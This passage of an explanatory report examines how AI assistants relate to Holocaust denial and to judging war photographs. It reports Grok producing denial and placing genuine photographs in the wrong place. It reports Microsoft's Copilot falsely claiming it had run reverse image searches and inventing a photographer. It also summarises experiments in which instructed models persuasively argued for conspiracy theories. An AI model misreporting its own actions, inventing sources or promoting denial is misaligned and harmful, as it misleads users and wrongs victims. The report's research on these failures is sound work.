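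Prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a step that comes before any decision on whether to hold a trial. The judges can summon them for this purpose or, if they do not appear, issue a warrant with the same effect (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in late August Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for this step in Musk's case in a forthcoming book. No decision by the judges had been reported by early December 2026, so the French courts have yet to rule on whether an assistant's answer can amount to criminal denial.

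LDH and SOS Racisme also referred the post to Arcom, the French regulator that oversees online platforms. French officials told Arcom that the post might breach the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission called some of Grok's output "appalling", but it opened its investigation of Grok in January 2026 after sexualised deepfakes spread. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asks what to expect for more contested content if regulators cannot enforce the law over child abuse images. Denial is a good example of such content because it is illegal in only some EU countries.

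### What the ADL's index measures

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published an index in January 2026 that ranks six assistants. Scores out of 100 ranged from 21 for Grok to 80 for Anthropic's Claude. The scores measure something much broader than how often an assistant denies the Holocaust.

ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 chats that researchers held between August and October 2025. The chats covered 37 subjects in three categories, which ADL calls "anti-Jewish", "anti-Zionist" and "extremist". Human and AI evaluators judged whether each model recognised a harmful idea and argued against it. An assistant could therefore lose points for summarising a hateful document without criticising it, even if it did not endorse the document.

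The models were better at refuting Holocaust denial and old claims about Jewish control of the media than "anti-Zionist" or extremist material. They did best on survey questions and worst when a user asked them to summarise a document. In some of those summaries, they supplied arguments for a hateful theory without any counterarguments.

The "anti-Zionist" category is the most open to criticism. ADL describes it as antisemitism aimed at Zionists or Zionism, but people disagree about where criticism of Israel or Zionism becomes antisemitic. The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism, which a group of scholars published in 2021, holds that opposing Zionism as a form of nationalism is not in itself antisemitic. An assistant that followed the declaration could lose points with evaluators who followed ADL. Historians have no comparable disagreement about the gas chambers, so the separate results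 for denial are a better guide to it than an overall score that combines the two subjects.

ADL designed the chats to reflect ordinary users rather than people trying to provoke a model. It cautions that the results describe the models at one point in time. Developers have since replaced the leading models it tested, so the ranking is out of date.

### UNESCO's 2024 warning

In June 2024 UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, warned that generative AI could distort the record of the Holocaust and fuel antisemitism. IHRA's *New UNESCO report warns that Generative AI threatens Holocaust memory* summarises UNESCO's examples. ChatGPT had invented a "Holocaust by drowning" campaign in which the Nazis drowned Jews in rivers and lakes. An app that let users chat with simulated historical figures had presented Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, as uninvolved in the Holocaust and as having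 tried to prevent violence against Jews.

Later audits have supported the warning about invented details. UNESCO also worried that developers might train their models on denial websites. They may have done so, but the clearest cases since then involve a different danger, a company changing its own product's instructions. The damage in July 2025 followed an instruction that xAI had added, and better training data might not have prevented it.

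UNESCO saw the problem as urgent partly because young people use AI so much. It cited a figure that 80% of people aged 10 to 24 use AI several times a day for education, entertainment and other purposes. That figure is little evidence of where they learn history, and most of the pupils Hale and colleagues surveyed in England had never used a chatbot to learn about the Holocaust.

### Where people come across denial

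The Grok cases prove that an assistant can produce denial. Assistants would amplify denial only if they also exposed people to more of it than those people would otherwise see, and if those people believed it and kept believing it.

Denial was a serious problem on social media before ChatGPT existed. Experts at the Oxford Internet Institute examined almost 4,000 posts about the Holocaust from the summer of 2021, in English, French, German and Spanish. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Calls Findings ‘Urgent Wake-Up Call’* reports that nearly half of the posts on Telegram denied or distorted the Holocaust, as did 15% on Twitter (now X) and nearly 10% on Facebook.

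In Ortu and colleagues' audit, models very rarely endorsed a revisionist account in answer to a neutral request. The UN's 15% figure for Twitter includes distortion as well as denial, so a closer comparison also counts the models' softened and falsely balanced answers. By that measure, the models' failure rates ranged from somewhat below 15% to about twice that. The comparison is still rough, because the audit used events that governments or movements had disputed, while the UN looked at any post about the Holocaust. It suggests that outright denial is much rarer from assistants than on social media, but it is less certain that distortion is rarer too.

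Grok complicates the comparison because it is both an assistant and an account on a social network. Unlike an answer in a private chat, the Auschwitz post was public, and other users could share it like any other post.

### The NPR and NewsGuard test

The best comparison between chatbots and search engines is a test that NPR and NewsGuard published in August 2026. It used false stories about current events that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025, such as a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Few of the published examples concern atrocities, so the results are only indirect evidence about denial.

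Huo says the researchers turned each of the 15 stories into two questions, one neutral ("Did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("Why did this happen?"). In mid-July they put all 30 questions, in English, to the six chatbots that Americans use most, and compared the replies with NewsGuard's fact checks. An answer counted as a debunk only if it was right from the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the correct conclusion. The chatbots met this strict standard about three-quarters of the time on average.

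To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR looked at complete failures, in which nothing in the answer challenged the false story. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often even though this standard was lenient for search engines, which needed only one accurate link to pass. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worst overall, although Google's, unlike Bing's, debunked most of the stories. Google objected to the method and argued that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links.

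The standard was also lenient towards chatbots. Meta AI repeated the story about Ukrainian soldiers and credited it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. In the sixth paragraph, Meta AI noted that it could find no official confirmation. That caveat kept the answer from counting as a complete failure, but many users would have stopped reading before reaching it.

These results are evidence against the claim that people encounter more falsehoods when they ask a chatbot than when they search the web. The results apply best to English-language falsehoods that fact-checkers have already covered, because Morgan Wack's research suggests that fact checks in a model's training data greatly improve its answers.

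### Whether people believe a chatbot

Most research on chatbots and false beliefs concerns conspiracy theories. It is relevant here because Holocaust denial depends on one. If there had been no gas chambers, thousands of witnesses would have to have lied and someone would have to have forged the documents.

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published the best-known experiment in *Science* in 2024. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. One group then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to change their minds over three rounds, while a control group talked to the model about something else. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average in the first group. A professional fact-checker assessed 128 of the model's claims and rated none of them false.

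Costello and colleagues later tried the approach, with the ADL's support, on people who believed antisemitic conspiracy theories, and belief again fell, by roughly a sixth. This is probably because the model can answer the particular evidence a person finds convincing, which a general leaflet or museum panel cannot. Someone who brings up Leuchter's samples can hear about the lice and the Kraków tests instead of just being told that the Holocaust happened.

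Assistants can strengthen false beliefs as well as weaken them. In experiments that Costello and colleagues released in January 2026, 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue either for or against it. A version without the usual safeguards raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. The standard version had very similar effects, so OpenAI's safeguards did little to stop it from making the false case. Participants also rated the model that promoted the theory more favourably than the one that debunked it.

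In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual-sounding claims, which a user has little chance to check during a conversation.

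In all these experiments, researchers told the model which side to take. The results are therefore good evidence about a chatbot like Arya, whose maker wants it to argue for denial, and about propagandists who set up their own chatbots. They are weaker evidence about an assistant that makes a single false statement in answer to a neutral question. A person who reads one post from Grok has not had several rounds of replies to their own doubts, so the effect is probably smaller, though it could still matter if a million people see the post.

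### How long the effects last

In the 2024 experiment, the drop in conspiracy belief had not faded after two months. This is unusual for an attempt to change someone's mind, and it is the strongest evidence that assistants could help reduce denial. But the volunteers had agreed to talk to a model for several minutes, and committed deniers may refuse or choose a chatbot that agrees with them.

Persuasion on ordinary political issues faded more. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of the effect remained after a month. False beliefs from a chatbot also seem to be reversible. When Costello and colleagues followed the misleading conversation with a corrective one, the new belief in the conspiracy theory disappeared, though people outside the laboratory may not get that second conversation.

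Prevention may be easier. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it lost most of its ability to increase belief in conspiracy theories, even though its task was still to argue for them.

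## When an assistant judges whether a war photograph is real

AI assistants are poor judges of whether a war photograph is authentic, meaning that it is what it is claimed to be. In March 2026 they named the wrong country for a genuine photograph of graves from an attack, and they accepted as real a synthetic picture of a burial after the same attack. Specialised detection software can do better, but it also flags some real photographs as fake. Assistants are most useful when they supply a clue that someone can check elsewhere.

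### Synthetic, altered or miscaptioned

A person who asks whether a picture is "real" may want to know whether AI generated it, whether someone altered it, or whether it shows what the caption says. Answering one question does not settle the others. A photographer who brightens a picture has altered it but has not made the caption false. *SAFE-MR* (2026), a paper on detecting rumours, gives the example of a genuine flood photograph with the wrong place and date. A perfect AI detector would correctly find that the photograph was not AI-generated, but the caption would still mislead readers.

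### What an assistant does with an image

Reverse image search tools, such as TinEye, compute a digital fingerprint from an image's colours, shapes and textures and search a database for a match. Most assistants have worked differently. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* reports on a 2025 test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, in which chatbots seemed to describe a picture in words and then search the web for those words. This tends to find pictures of similar things instead of the same picture. One chatbot mistook an earthquake-damaged kitchen in Morocco for a shelled kitchen in Ukraine, because the description "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both.

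| Method | How it works | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse image search | Matches the image against published copies | Where and when the picture appeared earlier |
| Geolocation | Compares buildings, roads and terrain with maps and satellite images | Where the photographer stood |
| Forensic detection | Measures statistical traces that generators or editing software leave | How likely it is that AI made or changed the image |
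| Watermark reading | Looks for a hidden signal that an AI tool added | That a particular company's tool made or edited the image |
| An assistant's own judgement | Interprets the scene from learned patterns, often with a text search | Places, dates and sources worth checking |

Some assistants can use the other methods. Gemini can read Google's watermark, for instance, and GPT-5 sometimes appeared to run a reverse image search in the Tow Center's test. But a user may not be able to tell a tool's result from a guess, since both appear as text in the same chat. Microsoft's Copilot claimed to have run a photograph from the Myanmar earthquake through three reverse image search tools and read its metadata, the information that a camera stores in the file. The file had none, but Copilot named a John Smith as the photographer and Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow as the location.

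### The graves at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of US and Israeli strikes on Iran, munitions hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian state media later put the death toll at 168. On 2 March Reuters published an aerial photograph of workers digging rows of graves for the victims, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted it on X.

The next day an Indian lawyer and influencer told a politician who had shared the photograph that it showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, found that his reply had more than 600,000 views. AI assistants made the same kind of mistake when Gemini placed the photograph in Turkey and Grok attributed it to another disaster. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493*, which draws on a Guardian report, lists Turkey and Indonesia as the false locations.

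Alt News traced the picture to Reuters with a reverse image search and used Google Maps to match another view of the burial site to Minab's cemetery. Human Rights Watch (2026) had stronger evidence. Satellite images from 1 March show workers preparing the soil in one plot of the cemetery, about 3.5 kilometres from the school. Aerial imagery published on 2 March shows at least 100 grave locations, and a video from that day shows the digging. Photographs of the funerals on 3 March show crowds beside the graves and caskets inside some of them, and satellite images from 4 March show rows of new graves in the same plot.

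The photograph was authentic, and this evidence establishes where and when it was taken, but not every claim people made about it. Human Rights Watch could not verify the death toll or confirm that all 100 graves were for victims of the school attack. The minister, Araghchi, inaccurately described the dead as more than 160 "innocent young girls". The names that the organisation reviewed also included boys, women and men.

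The cause of the assistants' failures is unknown. Aerial pictures of mass burials look alike, so a search based on a description could easily return pictures of an earlier disaster that received more coverage. False posts may also have influenced the answers. When users asked Grok about a real image of the bombed school, it kept attributing the picture to a 2021 attack in Kabul for hours. Spanish fact-checkers cited in the EBU's *AI on the frontlines* found that Grok accepted unsupported messages from disinformation accounts.

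A synthetic picture of the burials, showing people leaning over body bags, was circulating at the same time. A British member of parliament was among those who shared it. Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics expert at the University at Buffalo, told Full Fact that several shrouds carried identical portraits and that some people in the background had smeared, featureless faces or warped limbs. The account that posted the earliest copy Full Fact found said it had shared the AI-generated picture "symbolically".

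Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro both judged this picture to be real when Full Fact tested them. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developers' channel. It said that when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, Gemini consistently debunked them. By then, though, Gemini could find fact checks online.

Making assistants more suspicious might have helped prevent the error about the synthetic burial, but it would have given people another reason to reject the photograph of the graves.

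### Photographs of hunger in Gaza

In July 2025 newspapers around the world printed a photograph of a girl in Gaza pleading for food. Abdel Kareem Hana had taken it for the Associated Press in Gaza City on 26 July. Grok told users that it showed a girl from the Yazidi minority fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq in August 2014.

Grok's answers included specific details that made its claims look researched. One answer, quoted in Dirga's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (2025), credited the Reuters photographer Rodi Said and gave the date as 11 August, while another, in DW's *Grok gets it wrong on Gaza's malnourished kids* (2025), gave 10 August. Said did photograph Yazidi refugees in the year Grok gave, but Dirga found no picture of his that matched. AP's archive settled the question, since it holds 11 photographs from the same food distribution. Another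 AP picture shows the girl from a different angle.

On 28 July, after users objected, Grok corrected its answer and identified the photograph as being from Gaza, but it repeated the original error the next day. A correction in one conversation does not retrain the model, so the same mistake can return when someone else asks.

The AI researcher Adam Berry suspected that xAI's instructions, which told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, might have contributed. In August, Grok said that an AFP photograph of Mariam Dawwas, an emaciated nine-year-old in Gaza, was taken in Yemen in 2018, and critics accused a French lawmaker who had posted the photograph of spreading disinformation. Arab News' *Grok, is that Gaza?* (2025) reports that Le Chat, an assistant from the French company Mistral, also placed the photograph in Yemen. xAI's instructions therefore cannot explain every error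 of this kind.

It was still reasonable to ask where such pictures came from. Grok wrongly told another user that photographs of a hungry child in Gaza came from a hospital in Hodeida, Yemen, in 2016. In a separate case, The JC reported that a news outlet's social media post about Gaza had used a photograph that did come from a Hodeida hospital in 2016. Both cases involved pictures of a malnourished child, so telling them apart depended on their publication history.

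### Invented heatmaps from Tehran

Some people decide that a photograph is fake and then produce technical-looking evidence for it. Two researchers at the human rights organisation WITNESS, anlen and Alimardani (2026), describe two such cases in *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*.

On 1 March 2026, Erfan Kouchari, a photographer for a state-affiliated Iranian news agency, photographed the aftermath of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran. A user on X then posted coloured "heatmaps" of his pictures, along with replies from Gemini and ChatGPT, and declared the photographs very likely AI-generated. Genuine forensic heatmaps use colour to mark suspicious areas of an image, but the coloured areas in these heatmaps did not correspond to any meaningful flaw, and the legend read "Low / High / Map". İlke Demir, who runs a company that traces the origins of media, thought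 AI had probably generated the heatmaps themselves.

Kouchari posted the original and edited versions of his pictures side by side. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had photographed the scene seconds after Kouchari from another position, with different victims in the frame. The two men worked for the same photo agency, so they were not fully independent witnesses, but a forger would have had to invent two consistent views.

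In the other case, people misused real forensic software. On 9 March *The New York Times* published a photograph of a crowd in Tehran after the announcement of Iran's new supreme leader. In a thread that had more than 600,000 views, an account calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute said the photograph was fabricated and cited an error level analysis. This technique resaves an image and maps how much each area changes, because a pasted section may change differently from its surroundings. But the account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the app's buttons, and taking a screenshot adds its own compression patterns.

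There was reason to distrust pictures from Iran. *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026) describes how synthetic and altered images from the Iranian agency SalamPix reached *Der Spiegel*, the Dutch broadcaster RTL and DW itself. ANP, the largest Dutch news agency, removed about 1,000 pictures related to Iran. Most newsrooms had trusted the larger agencies that passed the images on. One of these agencies, Abaca Press, had also distributed Kouchari's genuine photographs. An agency's credit is therefore useful evidence, but it cannot replace a second view of the scene.

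### Tests of assistants

The Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten photographs by professional photojournalists and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. Only 14 of 280 answers, or 5%, got the place, date and photographer all right. GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter right. Every chatbot called at least one of the real photographs AI-generated, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did so for six of the ten.

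An answer with the right town and day still failed if it named the wrong photographer. The chatbots were best at identifying places, then dates, then photographers. Getting the place wrong often led to further mistakes. Grok mistook a picture of floods in Valencia, Spain, for one of Venice because it gave too much weight to a "Venice Beach" T-shirt.

In August 2025 the investigative group Bellingcat tested 24 models only on their ability to find where a photograph was taken. It used 20 of its staff's own holiday photographs and scored the models from 0 to 10, with partial credit, as GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports. Google's AI Mode came first and was the only model to identify a beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, which GPT-5's stronger versions placed in France. In Bellingcat's June trial, o4-mini-high had come first and beaten Google Lens, Google's reverse image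 search tool. GPT-5 did considerably worse than this older model, so a newer assistant is not always better at this task.

Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the scores are out of date, but more recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. In a trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months, many of them about pictures or videos. The charity did not calculate an error rate. It mostly gave the models links to posts, and OpenAI said this made a material difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model in the trial, classified real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact had published its fact check.

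Assistants can also fail to recognise synthetic pictures made with their own developers' tools. *The New York Times* asked ChatGPT to create a photograph of two people laughing and then to judge whether it was real. Thompson reports in *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* that ChatGPT could not detect the fake it had just made. Generating an image doesn't give a model a memory of its output, so it has to judge the file like any other.

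### Tests of detectors

Detectors learn to tell real images from synthetic ones by training on large collections of both. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, May 2026) reports NewsGuard's test of five commercial detectors. The test used 15 authentic images related to the Iran war, a lightly retouched copy of each, and a copy of each altered with AI to change its meaning, for example by adding smoke over a nuclear site.

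| Detector | Real images flagged as AI | Lightly retouched images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 93% |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 80% |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 87% |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 27% |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 27% |

The tools wrongly flagged real images in 10 of 75 results (13.3%). Hive and Sightengine flagged no real images, but they caught the fewest heavily altered copies. Sightengine missed 10 of the 15, while AI or Not caught them all. At least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images, partly because the companies define the boundary between retouching and fakery differently.

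Fifteen images are too few to show that a detector never flags real ones. A tool that wrongly flagged 15% of real images would still get all 15 right about one time in eleven. Hive had in fact rated an authentic video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a café as 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. Someone had apparently blurred the background slightly, and users cited Hive's result as proof that Netanyahu was dead.

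Thompson reports a more favourable result. In over 1,000 scans, more than a dozen tools did better on real images than on fakes. The type of picture tested may explain the difference. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can lead to real photographs being flagged as fake, and that photographs from conflict zones often have several of these.

Compression is another likely cause of error. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested a combination of five detectors on 2,000 images. The combination made 106 errors, including 66 real images that it called synthetic. The misclassified images were more compressed, with a median of 0.26 bytes per pixel against 0.36 for the rest. Three of the five detectors depend on fine-grained traces that compression removes. War photographs often reach the public as screenshots or copies that a platform has compressed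 again.

Laboratory scores can overstate how well detectors work in practice. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) collected 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated with claims about public events, along with 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. All ten specialised detectors scored lower on this collection than they averaged on eight other benchmarks. For 37% of the fakes, at least three-quarters of the detectors labelled the image real. *Déjà VAE* (2026) also finds that a widely used benchmark overstates how detectors perform on images in circulation.

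### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the images it flags as synthetic. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 images, of which 50 are synthetic. Its detector catches 90% of the synthetic images and wrongly flags 10% of the real ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Real | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

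Of the 140 flags, 95 fall on real photographs. A flagged image is therefore more likely to be real than synthetic, with a 32% chance of being synthetic. The general formula is

P(synthetic | flag) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of images that are synthetic, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of real images that it wrongly flags. If half of the 1,000 images were synthetic, the same detector would raise 450 correct flags and 50 false ones, so a flag would be right 90% of the time. A detector cannot know which situation it is in, and the percentage on a user's screen usually takes no account of it.

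A flag still raises the probability that an image is synthetic from 5% to 32%, which is enough to justify looking harder at the image but not calling it fake in public. The absence of a flag is more reassuring in this example, because only five of the 860 unflagged images are synthetic. But this assumes that the detector catches 90% of fakes, and the results from *WildAIGC-Bench* make that doubtful for pictures that circulate online.

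A second detector helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If two such detectors erred independently, both would flag about 41 synthetic images and about ten real ones, so roughly four in five of the images flagged by both would be synthetic. If both failed on the same compressed photographs, the second would add nothing.

### Watermarks and content credentials

A watermark reader looks for a signal that an AI company deliberately added to an image, rather than guessing from traces. Google's SynthID changes pixels in ways people cannot see but Google's software can detect. Schenk (2026), in *AI Photo Of Khamenei Body Pulled From Rubble By Rescue Workers*, used Gemini to find this mark in a supposed photograph of the body of Iran's supreme leader. Google's detector also found the mark in a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag that an Iranian embassy had posted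 after the Minab attack. SynthID is now used outside Google too. Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI* reports a SynthID mark showing that the image came from OpenAI's tools.

In the same month, Gemini was right about the picture of the supreme leader and wrong about the photograph of the graves. It could read a mark in the first, but a genuine photograph like the second has no such mark.

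An image without a watermark may still be AI-generated, because many generators add no mark and heavy editing may damage one. A watermark can mean that AI produced only part of the image, so it does not prove that the whole scene is invented. Someone who brightens a genuine photograph with an AI editor may get a watermarked copy, and others could then cite the mark as proof that the event never happened.

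Content credentials are a record attached to an image file that can show which camera or program produced the image, when, and what edits followed. A cryptographic signature makes later tampering with the record detectable. The main technical standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

Few images carry a provenance credential. Most cameras don't create one, a screenshot or an upload to a social network can remove it, and a photographer in a dangerous place may have good reason to remove identifying details. A missing credential is therefore almost no evidence about whether a picture is genuine. A valid credential doesn't guarantee that the caption is accurate, since a camera will also sign a picture of a staged scene.

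anlen and Alimardani propose that photo agencies should at least require basic credentials. In Kouchari's case, a signed original would have been better evidence than the comparison he posted on Instagram, though people who distrusted his employer might have rejected that too. It would have done less about SalamPix unless agencies had also refused unsigned pictures, which would exclude many genuine photographs by witnesses with ordinary phones.

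### The case for a first check

Reverse image search fails when a picture has never appeared online, as with a video a witness has just posted. An assistant can still read a blurred shop sign, recognise a style of building or suggest a region from the vegetation. Foeke Postma, who ran Bellingcat's tests, told CJR that assistants help him interpret details he might miss. Their speed also matters to an organisation such as DW, which receives about 140,000 agency images a day.

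Full Fact's *From London to Java* describes how the charity's fact-checkers, while trying to locate a viral video, asked ChatGPT about similar clips. It supplied coordinates that led them to a match on Google Street View, outside a school's dormitories in Indonesia. Because they double-checked everything ChatGPT told them, they noticed that the match was for one of the similar clips, not the viral video.

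One objection to offering clues is that most people who ask an assistant about a picture are not fact-checkers and want a verdict. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told CJR that without some expertise a user cannot tell a good answer from an invented one. His point is a strong argument against verdicts but a weaker one against clues, because anyone can open a link or compare a building with a street view.

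When an assistant says that a photograph is old, the user can ask for the older copy. If Hana's picture had come from Iraq in 2014, a copy from before July 2025 should exist, but Grok never produced one. Failing to find a copy proves much less than finding one. In the Tow Center's test, GPT-5 called a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza AI-generated because it could not find it at any reputable news agency.

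## Testimony, doubted and simulated

Testimony is an account given by a person who takes responsibility for its truth. A survivor who describes a massacre in court claims to have been there, faces questions about it and risks punishment for lying. A language model can generate the same sentences, but it did not witness the massacre and nobody can hold it responsible for their truth. AI gives people a new excuse to dismiss real witnesses as fake. It also lets developers and campaigners create witnesses who never existed, or make real ones appear to say things they never said.

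A witness can vouch for an account without appearing in court. Zalmen Gradowski, who buried his notes at Auschwitz, died before anyone could question him, but historians know who he was and can compare his notes with other evidence. An anonymous account also counts if a court or researcher knows who the witness is. Although a video is not itself testimony, it often depends on a witness who says, "I filmed this from my roof on Tuesday," and anyone who calls the video a fake is also accusing that witness of lying.

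### Experiments on the liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in 2018 for the benefit a wrongdoer gains when the existence of fakes makes it plausible to call real evidence fake. The audience only has to know that convincing fakes are possible, even if the liar never produces or points to one. Chesney and Citron therefore warned that teaching the public about deepfakes could make such denials more believable.

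*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the idea in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of an embarrassing or insensitive remark that one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had really made. Most read about the remark, but in two experiments some watched a video of it instead. In four experiments, participants then saw either no response from the politician or an invented one that falsely dismissed the story as misinformation or the video as a deepfake. One version of the response stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

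| How participants learned of the remark | Response stressing uncertainty | Response blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| Text, November 2022 | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video, November 2022 | No clear effect | +0.14 |

The figures show the change in support, in standard deviations, compared with no response. Political psychologists consider 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one. In the February 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read about the remark opposed the politician when they saw no response, compared with 32 to 34% of those who saw a false claim of misinformation. Even supporters of the opposing party became less hostile.

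The effect on belief was less consistent. In most experiments, the false claims raised support without clearly reducing belief in the story. In the last experiment, the researchers asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words, and the share who believed it fell from 44% to about 35%. The claims had no measurable effect on trust in the media in any experiment.

Another result casts doubt on how much claiming fakery adds. A claim of misinformation worked better than an apology but was only "at least as effective" as a plain denial, which politicians could use long before deepfakes existed. In one experiment, a fact check also eliminated the politician's gains.

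The experiments concerned offensive remarks, not killings, so they are only indirect evidence about atrocities. A massacre usually leaves more evidence than a remark, but people abroad often learn about it from written reports, and the false claims worked best against text. The results for video may also be out of date. Between the two video experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. In a Brookings article, the researchers suggest that false claims may become more effective as awareness grows.

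Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) revisited the question for video. Holistic News' *Even a Real Recording Can Be Called a Deepfake. Infocalypse Is Coming*, which appears to describe their study, reports that politicians who disowned a genuine recording received higher ratings for competence and credibility. It also reports that people who saw the denial were more likely to believe the video was manipulated. If that account is right, video is weaker protection against false denials than it was in 2021.

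### Officials who blame AI

In July 2026 President Donald Trump suggested that images from the bombed school in Minab might be synthetic. Three weeks earlier, Pamuk and Singh (2026) had reported in *Trump says it may never be known who was at fault* that an initial US military investigation found American forces likely responsible for the strike. The Pentagon had not acknowledged any preliminary findings.

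Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026) gives the full exchange, from a Fox News interview on 14 July. The interviewer, Trey Yingst, mentioned images of fragments that appeared to come from American Tomahawk missiles and asked whether old intelligence or a mistake could have led to the strike. Trump said this was possible, but "it's also possible that those images that you have are AI generated". He added that the Iranians were very good at making such images and that he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

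Trump said only that images of the bombed school in Iran could be AI-generated, and he offered no evidence that they were. His claim is hard to disprove because almost any image could be synthetic. But even if the pictures of fragments were faked, other evidence would still point to the United States. In Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI”* (2026), Samaneh Moafi of the research group Forensic Architecture says that videos of a second wave of strikes show the outline of a Tomahawk, a missile that, among the warring parties, only the United States has. The US military's own initial findings point the same way.

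An automated database then recorded the remark misleadingly. OECD's *Trump Claims AI-Generated Images May Fabricate Evidence of Minab School Attack* is an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents and does not represent the organisation's official views. It classifies the event as a hazard because fabricated images could mislead the public about a deadly attack. It omits the opposite danger, that an official might lead the public to reject genuine images.

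Officials on other sides have used the same argument. Schiff and colleagues cite the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad, who in 2017 answered an Amnesty International report by saying, "You can forge anything these days." That was years before the public could generate realistic pictures from a written description. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's analysis *How The Specter of AI Has Distracted from The Reality* (2024) found social media users repeating a Hamas representative's claim that visual evidence of war crimes on 7 October 2023 was "probably AI".

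### Saeed Ismail's blanket

Doubt can also harm a witness when the people raising it have no crime to hide. Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old who had fled his home in northern Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family. In May 2025, users of the social network Bluesky began accusing him of being an AI creation. Gizmodo's *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People* reports that the main accuser, who ran a pseudonymous account with more than 20,000 followers, had noticed the words "pealistic" and "spfcation" on a blanket in his photograph. Image generators often garble text, so the accuser took the words as a sign of AI.

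The blanket was real, and Ismail's mother had bought it at a market. He posted more photographs and a video of it, but the accusations continued. Gizmodo confirmed his identity with his Palestinian ID and a video call in which he walked around the room and showed the view from the window. The crowdfunding company GoFundMe had also verified his campaign. The accuser removed the claim but remained "very skeptical" and would not give Gizmodo a real name.

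Other people in Gaza had similar trouble. Sahar AlAjrami was photographed wearing sandals printed with the words "HAPPY LUCKY rlorE DNUI", which made people suspect the picture was AI-generated. One accuser eventually found the same sandals in a Libyan shop's listing from June 2022, before image generators were widely available. The picture also showed AlAjrami's ten-year-old son with his leg in a cast. She says an Israeli drone had shot him in the foot.

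Some suspicion was reasonable. Bluesky had found networks in which one person ran hundreds of accounts, and Molly Shah, an activist who helps people in Gaza raise money, acknowledges that there are scammers but says they are a minority. A donor is sensible to ask for a video call before sending money. But misspelled text on a blanket is weak evidence for publicly declaring a stranger fake, since cheap goods with nonsense English are common in many countries.

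The accuser explained the mistake well. People get used to places online where half the pictures are synthetic, then assume the same proportion everywhere. A detector's flags mislead for the same reason when most of the images it checks are real.

### The case for "ambient uncertainty"

shirin anlen of WITNESS uses the term "ambient uncertainty" for a condition in which people doubt everything they see from a war. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, make the case that AI produces this condition. Their argument can be broken into six steps:

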